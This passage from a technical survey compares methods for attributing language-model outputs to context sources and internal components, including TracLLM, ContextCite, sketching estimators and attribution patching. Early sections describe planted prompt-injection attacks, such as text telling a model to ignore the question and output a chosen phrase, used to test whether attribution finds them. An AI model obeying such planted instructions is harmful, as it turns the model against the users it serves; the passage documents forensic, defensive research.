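| TracLLM | 0.96 | 645 | 0.89 | 144 |

Leave-one-out did badly because the malicious texts duplicated one another. Direct Shapley estimation with 20 orders was nearly as accurate as TracLLM on the long documents, but it took 4,280 seconds. Scoring each passage alone weakens the case for TracLLM most, because it was almost as accurate and more than 100 times faster on the long documents. That method suits this test, since every planted instruction could produce the wrong answer by itself.

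Wang and colleagues built attacks that need two texts to work. In one attack, the first text says that Bob's favourite phrase is "No idea", and the second is an instruction to ignore the question and output Bob's favourite phrase. Scoring each passage on its own found 14% of the malicious texts, while TracLLM, a slower search, found 95%. When the attacker planted only one instruction, the figures were 84% and 93%. An investigator who does not know how an attack works has a good reason to use TracLLM, although it takes several minutes per response, which is too slow for routine checks.

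TracLLM also proves a guarantee for its search with Shapley scores. If the output appears exactly when all the sources in some set are present, or exactly when at least one is, the search will find the whole set as long as K is at least the set's size. A group with none of these sources never changes the outcome, so its Shapley value is zero, while any group with at least one has a positive value. At most K groups have positive values, so the search cannot discard any of them. The proof assumes exact Shapley values, not estimates from 20 orders, and does not cover sources that work against the output.

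### What a group can hide

Group-first search can fail completely when a group contains sources with opposing effects. Suppose a group contains an injected instruction with an effect of +4.0 on the log-probability and, a few lines later, a warning against it with an effect of −3.9. If the effects add up, removing the whole group changes the log-probability by only 0.1. The search might instead keep a group that scores 0.3 because it contains a sentence that slightly influenced the phrasing. It would then discard both the instruction and the warning without testing them separately, even though exact leave-one-out would have ranked the instruction first.

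A better scoring method would not help, because Shapley values for groups also treat the two sources as a unit that is either present or absent. Smaller groups would reduce the risk but require more passes. Another option is to repeat the search with the sources grouped differently. If the groups were random, two given sources out of 2,000 would share a group of 50 about 2.5% of the time. But AttriBoT and TracLLM both group neighbouring text, and a warning is often next to the text it is about, so the two are likely to share a group.

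Repeated facts cause problems in both of AttriBoT's stages. If two copies of a fact are in different groups, both groups score close to zero and the search may discard both. If the copies are in the same group, removing that group has the full effect, so the search keeps it. But the second stage removes the copies one at a time, and each again scores close to zero. So even after finding the right 25,000 tokens, the search ranks the two sources that matter below one that affected only the wording.

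The same problem can distort the tests that researchers use to compare methods. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a procedure that masks each part of a page in turn, selects the part whose removal makes the answer least likely, and drops ambiguous cases. The procedure kept 68% of the questions whose evidence appeared once, but only 37% of those whose evidence was repeated elsewhere on the page. The second figure is based on only 30 questions, but a test set built this way would contain too few repeated facts and make one-at-a-time removal look more reliable than it is.

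Liu and colleagues strongly recommend removing duplicates before running AttriBoT. This is easy when a search engine has returned the same document twice, but paraphrases are harder to detect. In an agent's trajectory, the copies are often the model's own notes, so deleting them changes the run the investigator is trying to explain. TracLLM copes better with copies in different groups, because Shapley values divide the credit between them. When there may be more than K malicious texts, Wang and colleagues remove the K sources found, check whether the output has changed, and search again if it has not. With ten planted instructions, this took an average of 2.11 searches and found 80% of the malicious passages.

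### Tests on longer inputs

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a test of these shortcuts on more than 100,000 tokens. The longest contexts in the TracLLM paper had 40,000 words, or about 53,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues used them only to measure running time, with a single example at each length. On these contexts, direct Shapley estimation took 18 times as long as TracLLM.

Later papers have mostly used the shortcuts as baselines or looked for other approaches. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, replaces most of the removals with attention weights and reports 6 to 44 seconds per response. Almost all the accuracy and timing figures it gives for TracLLM in the main comparison are identical to the original ones, so they are not an independent check. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) uses plain leave-one-out on agents'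 records as one of its baselines, averaging the fall in log-probability over the tokens of the target behaviour. Liaw and colleagues aim to estimate all the leave-one-out effects from a number of runs that does not grow with n, but their experiment used 12 short paragraphs.

The compute formulas can be extended to a million tokens with some confidence, since they depend mostly on the number of tokens, but accuracy is much harder to extrapolate. In the HotpotQA test, a shortlist of ten sentences covered a quarter of the context and still missed 15% of the important ones. With 2,000 sources, a shortlist of ten would cover only 0.5% of them. Researchers could check a few cases of this size with an exact run, which would show which influential sources the faster searches had discarded. With caching, this would take about 1,000 pass-equivalents per response, or roughly three hours at ten seconds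 a pass.

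## Estimating every removal from a few model runs

Each run of leave-one-out attribution measures one source, so 2,000 sources need 2,000 runs. A run with half of the sources missing gives some information about all of them at once, and a few dozen such runs are often enough to work out which sources mattered. ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues published in 2024, has five steps:

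1. Flip a coin for each source to decide whether to keep or delete it, and repeat this to make m random versions of the context.
2. Run the model on each version and record p, the probability it gives to the original response.
3. Convert each p to log(p / (1 − p)).
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts this number by adding up one weight for each source present, plus a constant.
5. Read each source's weight as its attribution score.

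Statisticians call the converted number in step 3 a logit, a word researchers also use for a model's raw token scores. A sum of weights can fall outside the 0 to 1 range of a probability, but a logit can take any value. In the bridge example, a log-probability of −0.5 is a probability of 0.61 and a logit of 0.43, and a log-probability of −6.5 is a logit of about −6.5.

The fit in step 4 chooses the weights that minimise

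(1/2m) × Σ (actual logit − predicted logit)² + λ × Σ |weight|

The second term makes this a LASSO regression, which penalises every nonzero weight. A source gets a nonzero weight only if it improves the predictions by more than the penalty, so most weights end up at exactly zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues set λ to 0.01.

### Why a few runs can be enough

Without the penalty, fitting n weights takes at least n runs, no fewer than removing each source separately. The method can use fewer runs because it assumes that only a few sources matter.

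Suppose exactly one source out of 2,000 matters. The response is likely in runs that include this source and unlikely in the others, so the investigator looks for the source whose presence across runs matches the pattern of results. Eleven runs can produce 2,048 different patterns, just enough to give each source its own. Random patterns sometimes coincide, but after 20 runs the chance that even one irrelevant source matches by luck is about 0.2%. For a million sources, about 30 runs make a chance match similarly unlikely.

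If k of n sources matter, the number of runs needed is on the order of k log n, a known result in statistics. Going from 100 to 2,000 sources with the same k multiplies the runs by only about 1.65.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked the assumption on news articles and Wikipedia pages. They counted a source as relevant to a sentence in the response if deleting it changed that sentence's probability by at least a factor of two. The number of relevant sources was usually small, even in contexts with many sentences. In the Antarctica example, which has 98 sentences, 32 runs gave a good fit.

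Each run covers about half of the text, so 32 runs on a million tokens take 16 million token-evaluations, compared with 2 billion for exact leave-one-out over 2,000 sources. The KV cache rarely helps, because a random subset nearly always omits something near the beginning, but the runs are independent, so an investigator with enough machines can do them all at once. The same runs can be used to attribute every sentence in the response, since each run gives a probability for every token in the response.

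### How well ContextCite works

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with 32, 64, 128 and 256 runs on responses from Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. The tasks were summarising news, answering questions from a Wikipedia article and answering questions that need several documents. They compared it with leave-one-out, average attention weights, the size of the gradient at each source, and the similarity in meaning between source and response. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat all four, and more runs improved it. Attention weights did nearly as well on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini.

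ContextCite was also good at finding planted instructions. In one test, an optimised attack changed Llama-3-8B's answer in 91 of 100 cases, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90 of those 91. Most of its failures in other tests involved attacks that only partly worked. For example, an instruction to mention 10-ball in an answer about a pool player barely changed the response, and it ranked in the top three but not first.

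The contexts were short, averaging between 32 and 166 sentences. The longest had 872, and all had to fit in a window of 8,192 tokens. The scores predicted the effects of deletion less well when the sources were single words instead of sentences, perhaps because a response depends on more words than sentences and because words interact more strongly.

Random deletion handles duplicated information better than leave-one-out does. When two documents both give the bridge's opening date, half of the runs that omit one also omit the other. Each document therefore gets a weight near 3.0 on the log-probability scale, compared with a leave-one-out effect of 0.1.

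This advantage disappears with ten copies, because nearly every random subset keeps at least one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many sources with the same information may break the linear assumption, and suggest holding back a few runs to test the fit's predictions. But nearly all of those runs would also contain a copy, so the fit would correctly predict no change and pass the test.

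Butler and colleagues found that the accuracy of LASSO, a linear fit, levels off as the number of runs grows, because a sum of separate weights cannot represent interactions between sources. Their ProxySPEX method fits decision trees to the run results and then extracts the important combinations of sources. It kept improving after LASSO had stopped, but its budgets started at 2n log₂ n runs for n sources, following a rule of thumb that assumes the number of important terms grows with n. For 2,000 sources that is about 44,000 runs, 22 times as many as exact leave-one-out needs.

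Agents' records may also have too many relevant steps for a sparse fit. *Tokengeist* (2026) applied ContextCite to agent conversations with a median of 77 sentences, using 64 runs for each attribution. The paper notes that the fit has fewer measurements than unknowns and therefore returns only a few non-zero weights. The same was true in the Antarctica example, but it did no harm there because only two sentences mattered. It is more of a problem when an action depends on a long chain of earlier steps.

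### Choosing the subsets adaptively

ContextCite chooses all its subsets before running the model on any of them. After ten runs, though, an investigator usually has some idea of which sources matter and could use it to choose the next subsets. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) treats this choice as a bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who has to learn which slot machines pay best while playing them.

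CAMAB keeps a probability distribution over the weight of every source, initially centred on zero. In each round, it draws a random value for each weight, runs the model on the sources whose values are positive, and updates the distribution with the result. The first subset is therefore a random half of the context, as in ContextCite. In later rounds, sources that clearly support the response appear in nearly every subset, sources that work against it drop out, and uncertain ones keep changing. The scores are the average weights in the final distribution.

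Pan and colleagues compared CAMAB with Kernel SHAP, the Shapley estimator, on HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how far the average log-probability per token fell when they removed each method's three highest-scoring sentences.

| Runs | CAMAB | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.617 | 0.362 |
| 40 | 0.676 | 0.614 |
| 60 | 0.691 | 0.666 |
| 100 | 0.693 | 0.704 |

CAMAB with 40 runs did slightly better than SHAP with 60, and Pan and colleagues report that it needs up to 30% fewer model queries. On 200 questions with supporting facts marked by human annotators, CAMAB's top-ranked sentence was a marked fact 78% of the time, compared with 68% for SHAP. CAMAB's advantage shrinks as the number of runs grows, and SHAP is ahead at 100 runs. Pan and colleagues warn that CAMAB can settle on a poor solution if it stops exploring too early.

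ContextCite scored 0.591 with 40 runs, below both. This conflicts with Cohen-Wang and colleagues' own comparison, in which ContextCite found more influential sources than Kernel SHAP, especially with few runs. Different implementations may explain part of the conflict. Pan and colleagues ran ContextCite's official code with the full logits, while CAMAB and SHAP used only the log-probabilities available through commercial APIs.

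Adaptive selection is also slow on long inputs. Each subset depends on the result of the previous run, so the runs have to happen one after another. Forty runs over half a million tokens each, at five seconds a run, take more than three minutes. ContextCite's 32 runs can happen in parallel, so they take five seconds on 32 machines.

### Removal as a continuous weight

ContextCite and CAMAB both use a linear formula, and neither guarantees the accuracy of its scores. In November 2026, Liaw and colleagues published a method with an accuracy guarantee that depends on an assumption about the model. The method estimates leave-one-out effects, so repeated facts still get scores near zero.

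The method gives each source a removal weight w between 0 (fully present) and 1 (removed). Every attention head multiplies its unnormalised weight on each of the source's tokens by 1 − w, then rescales all its weights to add up to 1. For example, if the source is a single token that gets 20% of a head's attention, setting w to 0.5 halves this to 10% and leaves 80% for the other tokens, so the token's share after rescaling is 10/90, or 11%. Setting w to 1 has the same effect as deleting the source while every other token keeps its position.

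The log-probability of the response is now a smooth function φ of n weights, with φ(0) for the full context. A Taylor series expresses such a function through its derivatives at one point. For the removal of source i alone, it is

φ(source i removed) = φ(0) + Lᵢ + Qᵢᵢ + (terms of degree three and higher)

Lᵢ is the first derivative with respect to the weight of source i, and one backward pass computes it for all n sources. Q is an n × n matrix of second-order terms. Leave-one-out needs only the diagonal entries Qᵢᵢ, but computing them exactly would take about n passes.

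The degree-two case is small enough to work by hand. Take three sources and suppose that

φ(w) = −0.5 − 0.1w₁ − 0.1w₂ − w₃ − 5.8w₁w₂ − 2w₃²

Sources 1 and 2 are the two documents that give the opening date. As before, removing one gives −0.6 and removing both gives −6.5. Removing source 3 gives −3.5, an effect of 3. The first derivatives at the full context are −0.1, −0.1 and −1. They match the effect of removing either copy alone but capture only a third of source 3's effect, and Q₃₃ = −2 accounts for the rest. The other non-zero entries of Q are Q₁₂ = Q₂₁ = −2.9, which sum to −5.8, the extra change when both copies are removed together.

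Let g be a list of random signs, one for each source. Differentiating the gradient computation along g gives 2Qg without writing out Q. Halving this result and multiplying each entry by the sign of its source gives an estimate of the diagonal of Q.

| Signs g | Qg | Qg times the signs |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1 | −2.9, −2.9, −2 | −2.9, −2.9, −2 |
| +1, −1, +1 | +2.9, −2.9, −2 | +2.9, +2.9, −2 |
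| Average | | 0, 0, −2 |

The averages are exactly the diagonal entries. Adding the first derivatives gives −0.1, −0.1 and −3, which are the correct leave-one-out changes.

Each random direction is one sketch, which gives an estimate for every source. Source 3 doesn't interact with the other sources, so a single sketch estimates it correctly. The two copies interact strongly, so each sketch's estimate for them is 2.9 too high or too low. Averaging m independent sketches reduces the typical error to 2.9/√m, so reducing it to 0.1 would take 841 sketches, while removing source 1 and running the model would take one run.

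Liaw and colleagues therefore combine the two. Their algorithm also uses the sketches to find the K sources with the noisiest estimates, then removes those sources one at a time in exact runs.

The number of calls needed for a given error does not depend on the input length n. Let C² be the sum of the squared entries of Q. Each row's share of C² determines the noise in the estimate for its source, and at most K rows can have a share above C²/K. After exact runs for the K sources with the largest shares, m sketches reduce the error for every other source to about C/√(Km). With K = m, an error of ε takes about 2C/ε calls in total.

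The full result includes the higher-degree terms and must hold for all sources at once. This adds a logarithmic factor, so the number of calls is of order √(log(1/ε))/ε.

The method uses random complex numbers because random signs do not work beyond degree two. With signs, terms in a degree-three estimate in which another source appears twice do not average to zero, because the square of a sign is always 1. The squares of the complex numbers do average to zero. A single sketch then gives estimates for every degree up to a chosen limit, which Liaw and colleagues set at four in their experiment. For each source and degree, they drop the largest and smallest estimates before averaging, because a few can be far off.

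### Stability and the lower bound

The calculation works only if C stays moderate as n grows and the higher terms shrink quickly. This is the stability condition. Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, introduced it for a different problem, predicting how a model would behave if some of its training examples had been left out. Write ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ for the square root of the sum of the squares of all the degree-r coefficients. A function is stable if, for every positive B and every degree r from 1 up,

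‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ

for some function α. Liaw and colleagues' theorem uses the bound at B = 4, and guarantees an error of at most ε × α(4) for every source.

Gunn's sketches differentiate the output itself and would need on the order of log(n)/ε² calls for context attribution. Differentiating the gradient computation instead reduces 1/ε² to 1/ε. For ε = 0.01, ignoring logarithms and constants, this takes 100 calls rather than 10,000.

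Liaw and colleagues also prove that, in their oracle model, no method can do better by more than a constant factor. For each call, the investigator chooses a set of weights and a direction, and the oracle returns the output, the gradient and the gradient's derivatives along that direction. If φ contains only second-order terms, the investigator learns only the products of Q with two chosen vectors from each call. The problem is then to find the diagonal of an unknown table from such products.

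For a random d × d table, scaled to a fixed overall size, d/8 products still leave at least half of the diagonal entries uncertain by about 1/d each. The largest of these errors is of order √(log d)/d. Reaching accuracy ε therefore takes on the order of √(log(1/ε))/ε calls, the same order as the algorithm uses. The proof does not rule out a faster method that examines the model's computation directly.

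### How far the small test reaches

Liaw and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, at 64-bit precision. The prompt had 12 short chunks totalling about 650 words. Chunk 7 described a ceramic coating that turns blue when heated, and the question was what colour the coating turns. The other chunks were about unrelated subjects such as a giant turnip and a lantern festival.

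Chunk 7 had the largest gradient, so the researchers removed it in an exact run and used eight sketches to estimate the effects of removing the other 11. They repeated the experiment 128 times. The coefficients shrank over the four measured degrees, and the estimates varied less than those from Gunn's type of sketch. The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept and note that 12 exact runs, one per chunk, may be faster.

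Gunn's evidence for stability also comes from a very small model trained for 1,000 steps on a list of names. The coefficients shrank quickly up to degree 100, but Gunn did not measure how they change with model size or the amount of data.

The test is weak evidence about long inputs because ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ sums all interactions among sources, whose number grows with n. Unrelated chunks are also a favourable case. In the worked example, the two copies alone make α(4) at least 66. Keeping the error to 0.1 would then require an ε of 0.0015 and about 1,700 calls before counting constants, nearly as many as leave-one-out over 2,000 sources. This estimate is pessimistic because the algorithm would probably give both copies exact runs. But the experiment's shortcut, which chose sources for exact runs by gradient size, would miss them because each has a gradient of only −0.1.

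The guarantee is weaker with ten copies. If the log-probability falls by 6 only when all ten are removed, and φ represents this as a product of their ten weights, that one term makes α(4) at least 3,300. At ε = 0.01 the guarantee would then allow an error of at least 33, which makes it useless for estimating a drop of 6.

With the constants chosen in the proof, reaching an ε of 0.01 with a 1% chance of failure takes about 114,000 calls. The algorithm switches to exact leave-one-out when that takes fewer calls, as it would here even with 40,000 sources. Constants in proofs are often much larger than a method needs in practice, but nobody has measured how many sketches a long input requires.

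A call also takes more compute than a forward pass. With four Taylor terms, multiplying two series takes ten complex multiplications, each of which takes four real ones, so attention's arithmetic in the forward part alone could grow up to 40-fold.

Memory may be the tightest limit. Each sketch includes a backward pass, so at a million tokens it normally has to keep the half-terabyte of activations, counted at two bytes per number. Storing four complex coefficients for each number at 64-bit precision takes 32 times as much memory, or about 16 terabytes. Using 16-bit numbers would reduce this to about 4 terabytes, but no one has shown that the estimates, which depend on large positive and negative terms cancelling out, stay accurate despite the rounding errors. Gunn's sketches need more calls, but no backward pass and far less memory.

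### What sets the number of runs

The table below compares how the number of runs grows, ignoring constant factors. Here ε is in units of α(4), which is assumed not to grow with n, and a sketch counts as one run.

| Method | 100 sources | 2,000 sources | 40,000 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact leave-one-out | 100 | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| Sparse fit, 5 influential sources | 23 | 38 | 53 |
| Sparse fit, 50 influential sources | 100 (exact) | 380 | 530 |
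| Sketches, ε = 0.1 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Sketches, ε = 0.01 | 100 (exact) | 215 | 215 |

For both shortcuts, the number of runs depends mainly on the investigator's question and on how the model used the text. A planted instruction that changed an answer by itself takes few runs to find, because a rough estimate is enough to expose it. A summary of a long report may draw a little on each of hundreds of passages, and with 2,000 sources, a sparse fit stops saving runs once about 260 of them are influential. Showing that no part of a log had even a small influence on an action requires a small ε, and halving ε slightly more than doubles the number of sketches. Each run also takes more compute on a longer input.

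## Attribution patching and its errors

Attribution patching uses gradients to avoid nearly all of the 60 million runs that a layer-by-position sweep takes at a million tokens. Neel Nanda proposed it in *Attribution Patching* as a fast way to find candidates for exact patching, not as a substitute for it.

### A patch as a small step

Let M(a) be the metric, such as the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris", as a function of one activation a in the clean run. A patch replaces a with a′, the value from the other prompt, so it moves the activation by δ = a′ − a. If δ is small, the metric changes by about δ times its slope. This is a first-order Taylor expansion:

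effect of the patch ≈ δ · ∇M(a)

The gradient ∇M(a) contains one slope for each number in the activation. The dot product multiplies each number in δ by its slope and adds up the results.

In the Colosseum example, the exact patch changed the logit difference by −5. Suppose the activation had only two numbers, with δ = (2, −1) and a gradient of (−1.5, 0.5). The estimate is then 2 × (−1.5) + (−1) × 0.5 = −3.5, which has the right sign but is too small in magnitude by 1.5.

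One forward pass on each prompt gives a and a′ for every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient. Computing the estimates from these takes only simple arithmetic. In Nanda's example, patching every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes about as much compute as four forward passes, counting the backward pass as two, so it is about 30,000 times faster. Syed, Rager and Conmy used the same approximation in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* to score the connections between components.

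The estimates within one layer also add up, so an investigator can total the scores of a paragraph's tokens to score the paragraph, and can regroup the text without another run. Group ablation can miss an instruction and a warning that cancel each other out, but attribution patching already provides their separate scores. Cancellation can also make part of an activation look more important than the whole. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to first order, this happens exactly when the rest of the activation pushes the output the other way.

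### Large activations and LayerNorm

Nanda compared the estimates with exact patches in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model should complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". The estimates were accurate for the outputs of attention heads and for their queries, keys and values. They were inaccurate for the output of the first layer's neurons and for full activations, which are the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Swapping a full activation is a large step, and the slope at the starting point predicts its effect poorly.

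The 60-million-patch sweep covers only full activations, where attribution patching is least reliable. An investigator could instead score the output of each attention head. A million-token input has 1.9 billion head outputs at 32 heads per layer, but the same three passes score them all.

Nanda suspected that LayerNorm causes much of the error for full activations. LayerNorm rescales each activation to a standard size before passing it to a layer. A patch that only makes the activation longer therefore doesn't change the layer's input, so the gradient in that direction is zero. One proposed remedy treats the scaling factor as a constant.

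*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer et al., 2025) tested this explanation by fine-tuning GPT-2 models to work without LayerNorm. It compared attribution patching with exact patches of full activations on 480 IOI prompts, in GPT-2 Small with and without LayerNorm. Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching more accurate, as the average improvement per layer was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers. Most of the error in this model must therefore come from other nonlinear steps, such as attention and the neurons.

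### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues looked for important components that get low estimates, and found two common causes of this error. Overestimates do little harm, because the investigator can check the highest-scoring components with exact patches, but an important component with a low score never gets checked.

One is saturation. An attention weight close to 0 or 1 barely responds to a small change in its score, so its gradient is nearly zero even if the full patch would change it a lot. For keys and queries, their correction computes the patched attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the rest of the model:

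effect of a key or query ≈ (patched weights − clean weights) · (gradient of the metric with respect to the weights)

Doing this for every key and query takes less compute than two forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the metric by 3.0 directly and lowers it by 2.5 through a later layer, for a total effect of +0.5. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 20%, the two parts become +3.0 and −3.0, and the estimate is zero. GradDrop addresses this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute estimates across layers. In this example, blocking the layer responsible for the indirect effect gives an estimate of 3.0, while blocking any other layer still gives zero. In a 60-layer model the average is about 0.05, which is far below the true effect but may rank the neuron high enough for an exact check. GradDrop takes one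 backward pass per layer, or about half as many if the software reuses intermediate results.

AtP\*, the method with both fixes, can still miss important components, so Kramár and colleagues added a statistical check. They set aside the highest-scoring components, 1,024 in their example, and patch random subsets of the rest. For each remaining component, they compare the average effect of subsets with and without it. A statistical test then gives an upper bound on the effect of any component they missed, at a confidence level of 90%, 99% or 99.9%. Each subset takes one forward pass. The comparison assumes that the effects of components roughly add up.

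Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, using individual prompts of fewer than 20 tokens. Attribution patching found the most important components with fewer passes than any of the alternatives, and AtP\* did better still. AtP\* was only slightly less effective when the two prompts were unrelated fragments of text, which is encouraging for long inputs, where closely matched prompts are hard to write. But they are less confident about large components such as whole layers. For sweeps over every layer and token of a long context, they suggest patching random blocks of components together and then testing the members of the blocks with the largest effects.

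### Why saturation could get worse with length

Attention weights add up to 1, so the average weight falls as the input grows. If a head spreads its attention evenly over T tokens, each token gets a weight of 1/T. The slope of a weight p with respect to the token's own score is p(1 − p), which in this case is close to 1/T when the input is long.

Suppose a patch makes one token relevant and raises its weight to 0.5, which requires its score to rise by ln(T − 1). The table compares the actual rise in the weight with the linear prediction, which is the slope times the rise in the score.

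| Tokens | Starting weight | Rise in score | Actual rise in weight | Predicted rise | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 2.9 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 3 times |
| 100 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.045 | 11 times |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 9.2 | 0.50 | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 540 times |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | 0.50 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 36,000 times |

These figures are calculated from the softmax formula, not measured on a model. Changes this large are plausible, since a head that retrieves one fact from a million tokens must raise that token's score about 14 above the average. The experimental evidence comes from short prompts. In Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues found that many of the important components that attribution patching missed were keys and queries whose patches greatly changed an attention weight. Nanda also expected the method to fail when a crucial attention weight starts near zero and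 ends near one.

The error depends heavily on the direction of the patch. If the gradient comes from the prompt where the weight is 0.5, the slope is 0.25 and the linear estimate predicts a fall of about 3.5 instead of 0.5, a sevenfold overestimate that an exact patch would reveal. Computing gradients on both prompts takes one more backward pass and could catch some components that a single gradient misses. Using both gradients still fails if the weight is close to 1 in one prompt and close to 0 in the other, because both slopes are then tiny.

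The correction for keys and queries gives the exact change in the attention weights at any input length. It doesn't need the 2-terabyte attention pattern in memory, because software can compute the weights one row at a time from saved queries and keys, and obtain their gradients from the token values and the gradient at the head's output. But the correction applies only to the keys and queries themselves. For a neuron in layer 5 that influences attention in layer 20, attribution patching still uses the ordinary gradient, which has the same saturation problem.

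### Integrated gradients and second-order corrections

Integrated gradients measures the slope at several points along the way from a to a′ and averages the results:

effect of the patch ≈ δ · (1/S) × Σ ∇M(a + tδ), for S evenly spaced values of t between 0 and 1

As S grows, the average approaches the exact effect. In the million-token example, ten midpoints give the correct rise of 0.50 because the last few fall where the weight is changing quickly. But each component needs its own path, so S steps take S backward passes per component. Moving all the components together would take only S passes in total, although each slope would then come from a run in which the other components had changed too.

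Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, instead add the next term of the Taylor expansion:

effect of the patch ≈ δ · ∇M(a) + ½ δ · Hδ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. As in the sketching method, the software differentiates the gradient along δ to compute Hδ without building the full matrix. This requires a second backward pass and attention code that can be differentiated twice.

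In the Colosseum example, suppose Hδ = (−1.0, 0.4). The correction is ½ × (2 × (−1.0) + (−1) × 0.4) = −1.2, which moves the estimate from −3.5 to −4.7, closer to the true effect of −5. Zhang and Wang also divide the size of the correction by the size of the first estimate to get a reliability score, here 1.2/3.5 = 0.34, and recommend flagging estimates that score above 0.3. On Pythia-410M, this threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

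A second-order term helps less when the attention weight is saturated. The next table lists the number of passes each method needs on the million-token example, counted as Zhang and Wang do.

| Method | Predicted rise in weight | Passes for each component |
|---|---|---|
| First-order estimate | 0.000014 | none beyond the shared three |
| Second-order, one step | 0.00011 | 2 backward |
| Second-order, five steps | 0.37 | 10 backward |
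| Integrated gradients, ten steps | 0.50 | 10 backward |
| Exact patch | 0.50 | 1 forward |

This component's reliability score would be 6.9, so it would at least be flagged. The five-step version divides δ into five equal parts and applies the second-order formula to each.

Zhang and Wang tested their correction on five model families with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, using IOI and two other sentence-completion tasks. For the five components with the largest true effects, they averaged the absolute errors of the estimates and divided by the range of the true effects. Selected results are below, in per cent.

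| Model and task | First-order | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run |

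The correction worked well on IOI in GPT-2 and Llama. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th. On Pythia-410M, the patch was so large that a single correction overshot and doubled the error. Estimates for factual recall improved little on any model. Both multi-step methods become exact with enough steps, so an error that remains near 41% suggests that the output changes sharply somewhere along the path.

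The experiment also shows why earlier fixes fell short. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched neuron's activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting with only the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750%.

The bigger problem with this method is its compute. Each component needs its own Hessian-vector product, which takes more compute than an exact patch. The exact patch needs only one forward pass and has no approximation error. Correcting all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B therefore takes more compute than patching them all. Flagging doesn't avoid this, because the reliability score uses the same Hessian-vector product as the correction. Zhang and Wang mainly compare their method with ten-step integrated gradients, which they say would take about 25 GPU-days per task on models of 8 billion parameters or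 more. By their own count, though, their five-step correction, which they did run, takes just as many backward passes per head. Sketching, described earlier for context attribution, reduces the number of products by estimating the second-order terms of all components together.

### Correcting the estimates with a few exact patches

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found patterns in the errors. On GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the test error, and a component's error on some prompts predicted its error on others. Many components' errors on a single prompt also had the same sign. The paper's method, Guided-AP, has one version that uses the pattern across prompts and another that uses the pattern within a prompt.

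For a single prompt, the method works as follows:

1. Score every component in a layer with attribution patching.
2. Patch a small sample, chosen evenly from the low to the high scores, and record the error of each estimate.
3. Add the median of these errors to every estimate that remains unmeasured.
4. Spend the rest of the budget on exact patches of the highest-scoring components.

If the sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90, the median of 0.035 is a suitable correction for a typical component, while the mean of about 0.25 would distort the estimates for nearly all components. The sample also has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues used the errors of the highest-scoring components instead, the correction usually made the estimates worse, and on IOI it nearly doubled the error.

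They tested this version on neurons, with 256 exact patches per layer, and compared it with using the same running time only for exact patches of the highest-scoring neurons.

| Model | Reduction in error across three tasks | Remaining error, as a share of total effects |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17–26% | 0.7–1.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11–24% | 0.6–1.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14–18% | 0.7–1.1% |

These errors are much smaller than those in the head experiments, partly because the measure covers all the neurons and the largest estimates have been replaced with exact values. Single neurons are also small components, for which a linear estimate should work best. On 30 Gemma prompts, Guided-AP was more accurate than the second-order corrections and integrated gradients at the settings tested, and took about one to three seconds per layer.

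The version for many prompts learns each component's typical error from earlier prompts. On factual completion, it lowered the error of average effects by 75% to 79% in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, without any exact patches on the new prompts. On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, the same correction raised the error by 52%. The researchers attribute this to having measured only components with large estimates on the earlier prompts. They project that, where the correction helps, it takes 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much compute as its exact patches used.

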